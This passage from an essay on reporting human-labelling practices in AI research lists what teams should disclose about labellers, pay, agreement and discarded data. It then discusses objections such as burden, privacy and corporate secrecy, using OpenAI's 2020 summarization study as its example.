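| How the team recruited labellers, how many it hired, their relevant background, and the basis and rate of pay | Whose judgements are these, and did the pay reward rushing? |
| Training, pass marks, and how many people failed or lost the work later, with the reasons | Did agreement rise because people learned, or because those who disagreed left? |
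| The form of the judgement, how the team chose the summaries, and the order in which labellers saw them | Could length, position or a large number of easy pairs explain the result? |
| Labels per item, and how the team chose items for extra labels | How much does the result depend on one person's opinion of each item? |
| Agreement for each kind of item, with the number of items, the chance level and the treatment of ties | How much better than guessing are the labels, and on which items? |
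| Rules for discarding labels, when the team chose them, and how many labels it discarded | Would the result be the same with those labels included? |
| Every individual label, with anonymous codes for the labeller, item and batch | Can someone else check the figures above or combine the labels differently? |

Most entries are short. For the 2020 project, the main entry on agreement would report that labellers and researchers picked the same summary 77% of the time (± 2), compared with 50% by chance, when both summaries came from the smaller imitation model and neither person was indifferent. It would then give the number of comparisons.

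Teams are most likely to skip the fourth item, since it can make a project look harsh or badly run. It is also hard to reconstruct from anything else. Released labels can show that someone stopped working, but not whether that person resigned, ran out of time or was dismissed for disagreeing with the researchers.

A team that can release only one thing should probably release the individual labels. Other researchers can use them to calculate agreement, count the labels per item and test different rules for discarding data. They still need the instructions to know what question the labelers were answering.

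### Objections to detailed reporting

Shimorina and Belz (2022), who created the first two versions of the datasheet, admit that filling it in is a substantial burden. Belz and Thomson reply that it takes much less time after the first attempt, and that the gain in reliability is worth the effort. Mei and colleagues accept that a team working on a fast-moving model may reasonably put speed first, but want the team to say so. They also show that the essentials of a study can fit in one paragraph.

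Reporting is much easier while the project is running, because the team still has the instructions, pay rates and pass marks on file. The 2023 study found that a few years later, the people have often left and the files are gone. Keeping a dated log during the project takes less work than answering a stranger's questions afterwards. If the team copies every number from that log, it may also avoid mistakes like the audit's two sets of agreement figures.

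Privacy is a more serious objection to releasing labels and demographic details together. Five nationalities in the 2020 survey each make up 5% of respondents, or one person out of 20. If OpenAI had linked the survey to the labeller codes in its dataset, anyone who knew that a particular British person had worked on the project could probably have found all of that person's judgements and notes. OpenAI avoided this by keeping the survey anonymous and publishing each characteristic separately.

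That protection prevents anyone from using the release to test whether different groups of labellers preferred different summaries. A team that wants to allow such tests can merge small groups, publish only each group's results or give access to researchers who agree to keep the data confidential. It should tell labellers before they start what it will publish, and it should check their written comments for personal details.

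Companies may also want to keep their methods from competitors. Detailed instructions and worked examples can take months to develop, and they show what a company wants its model to do. Agreement rates, the number of labels per item and the rules for discarding data reveal much less. A company can publish these, say that it is withholding the instructions, and let an outside auditor read the instructions in confidence. Without at least such an audit, readers cannot check a claim that labellers followed the company's standard, even if agreement is high.

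The last objection is that researchers will fill in a form carelessly or generously, and nobody will check. Conferences already have reporting checklists, which authors complete themselves, and Mei and colleagues note that reviewers rarely verify the answers. *What Limits Us?* (2026) examined the limitations that language-technology papers admit to and found that only about 1% of papers mentioned missing documentation, incomplete code or similar barriers to repeating the work. That figure covers all kinds of research, so it is not directly comparable with the 2023 finding that fewer than 5% of human evaluations were repeatable from public information, but the contrast suggests that many authors either do not notice the gaps or do not mention them.

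Releasing the labels would help with this problem because outsiders could then check some of the answers. A longer form would not solve it. A reviewer who has the files can recalculate the agreement rate in a few minutes and compare it with the one in the paper. Readers can see that the number of comparisons in OpenAI's 2020 paper doesn't match the number of rows in its files only because the company published both.
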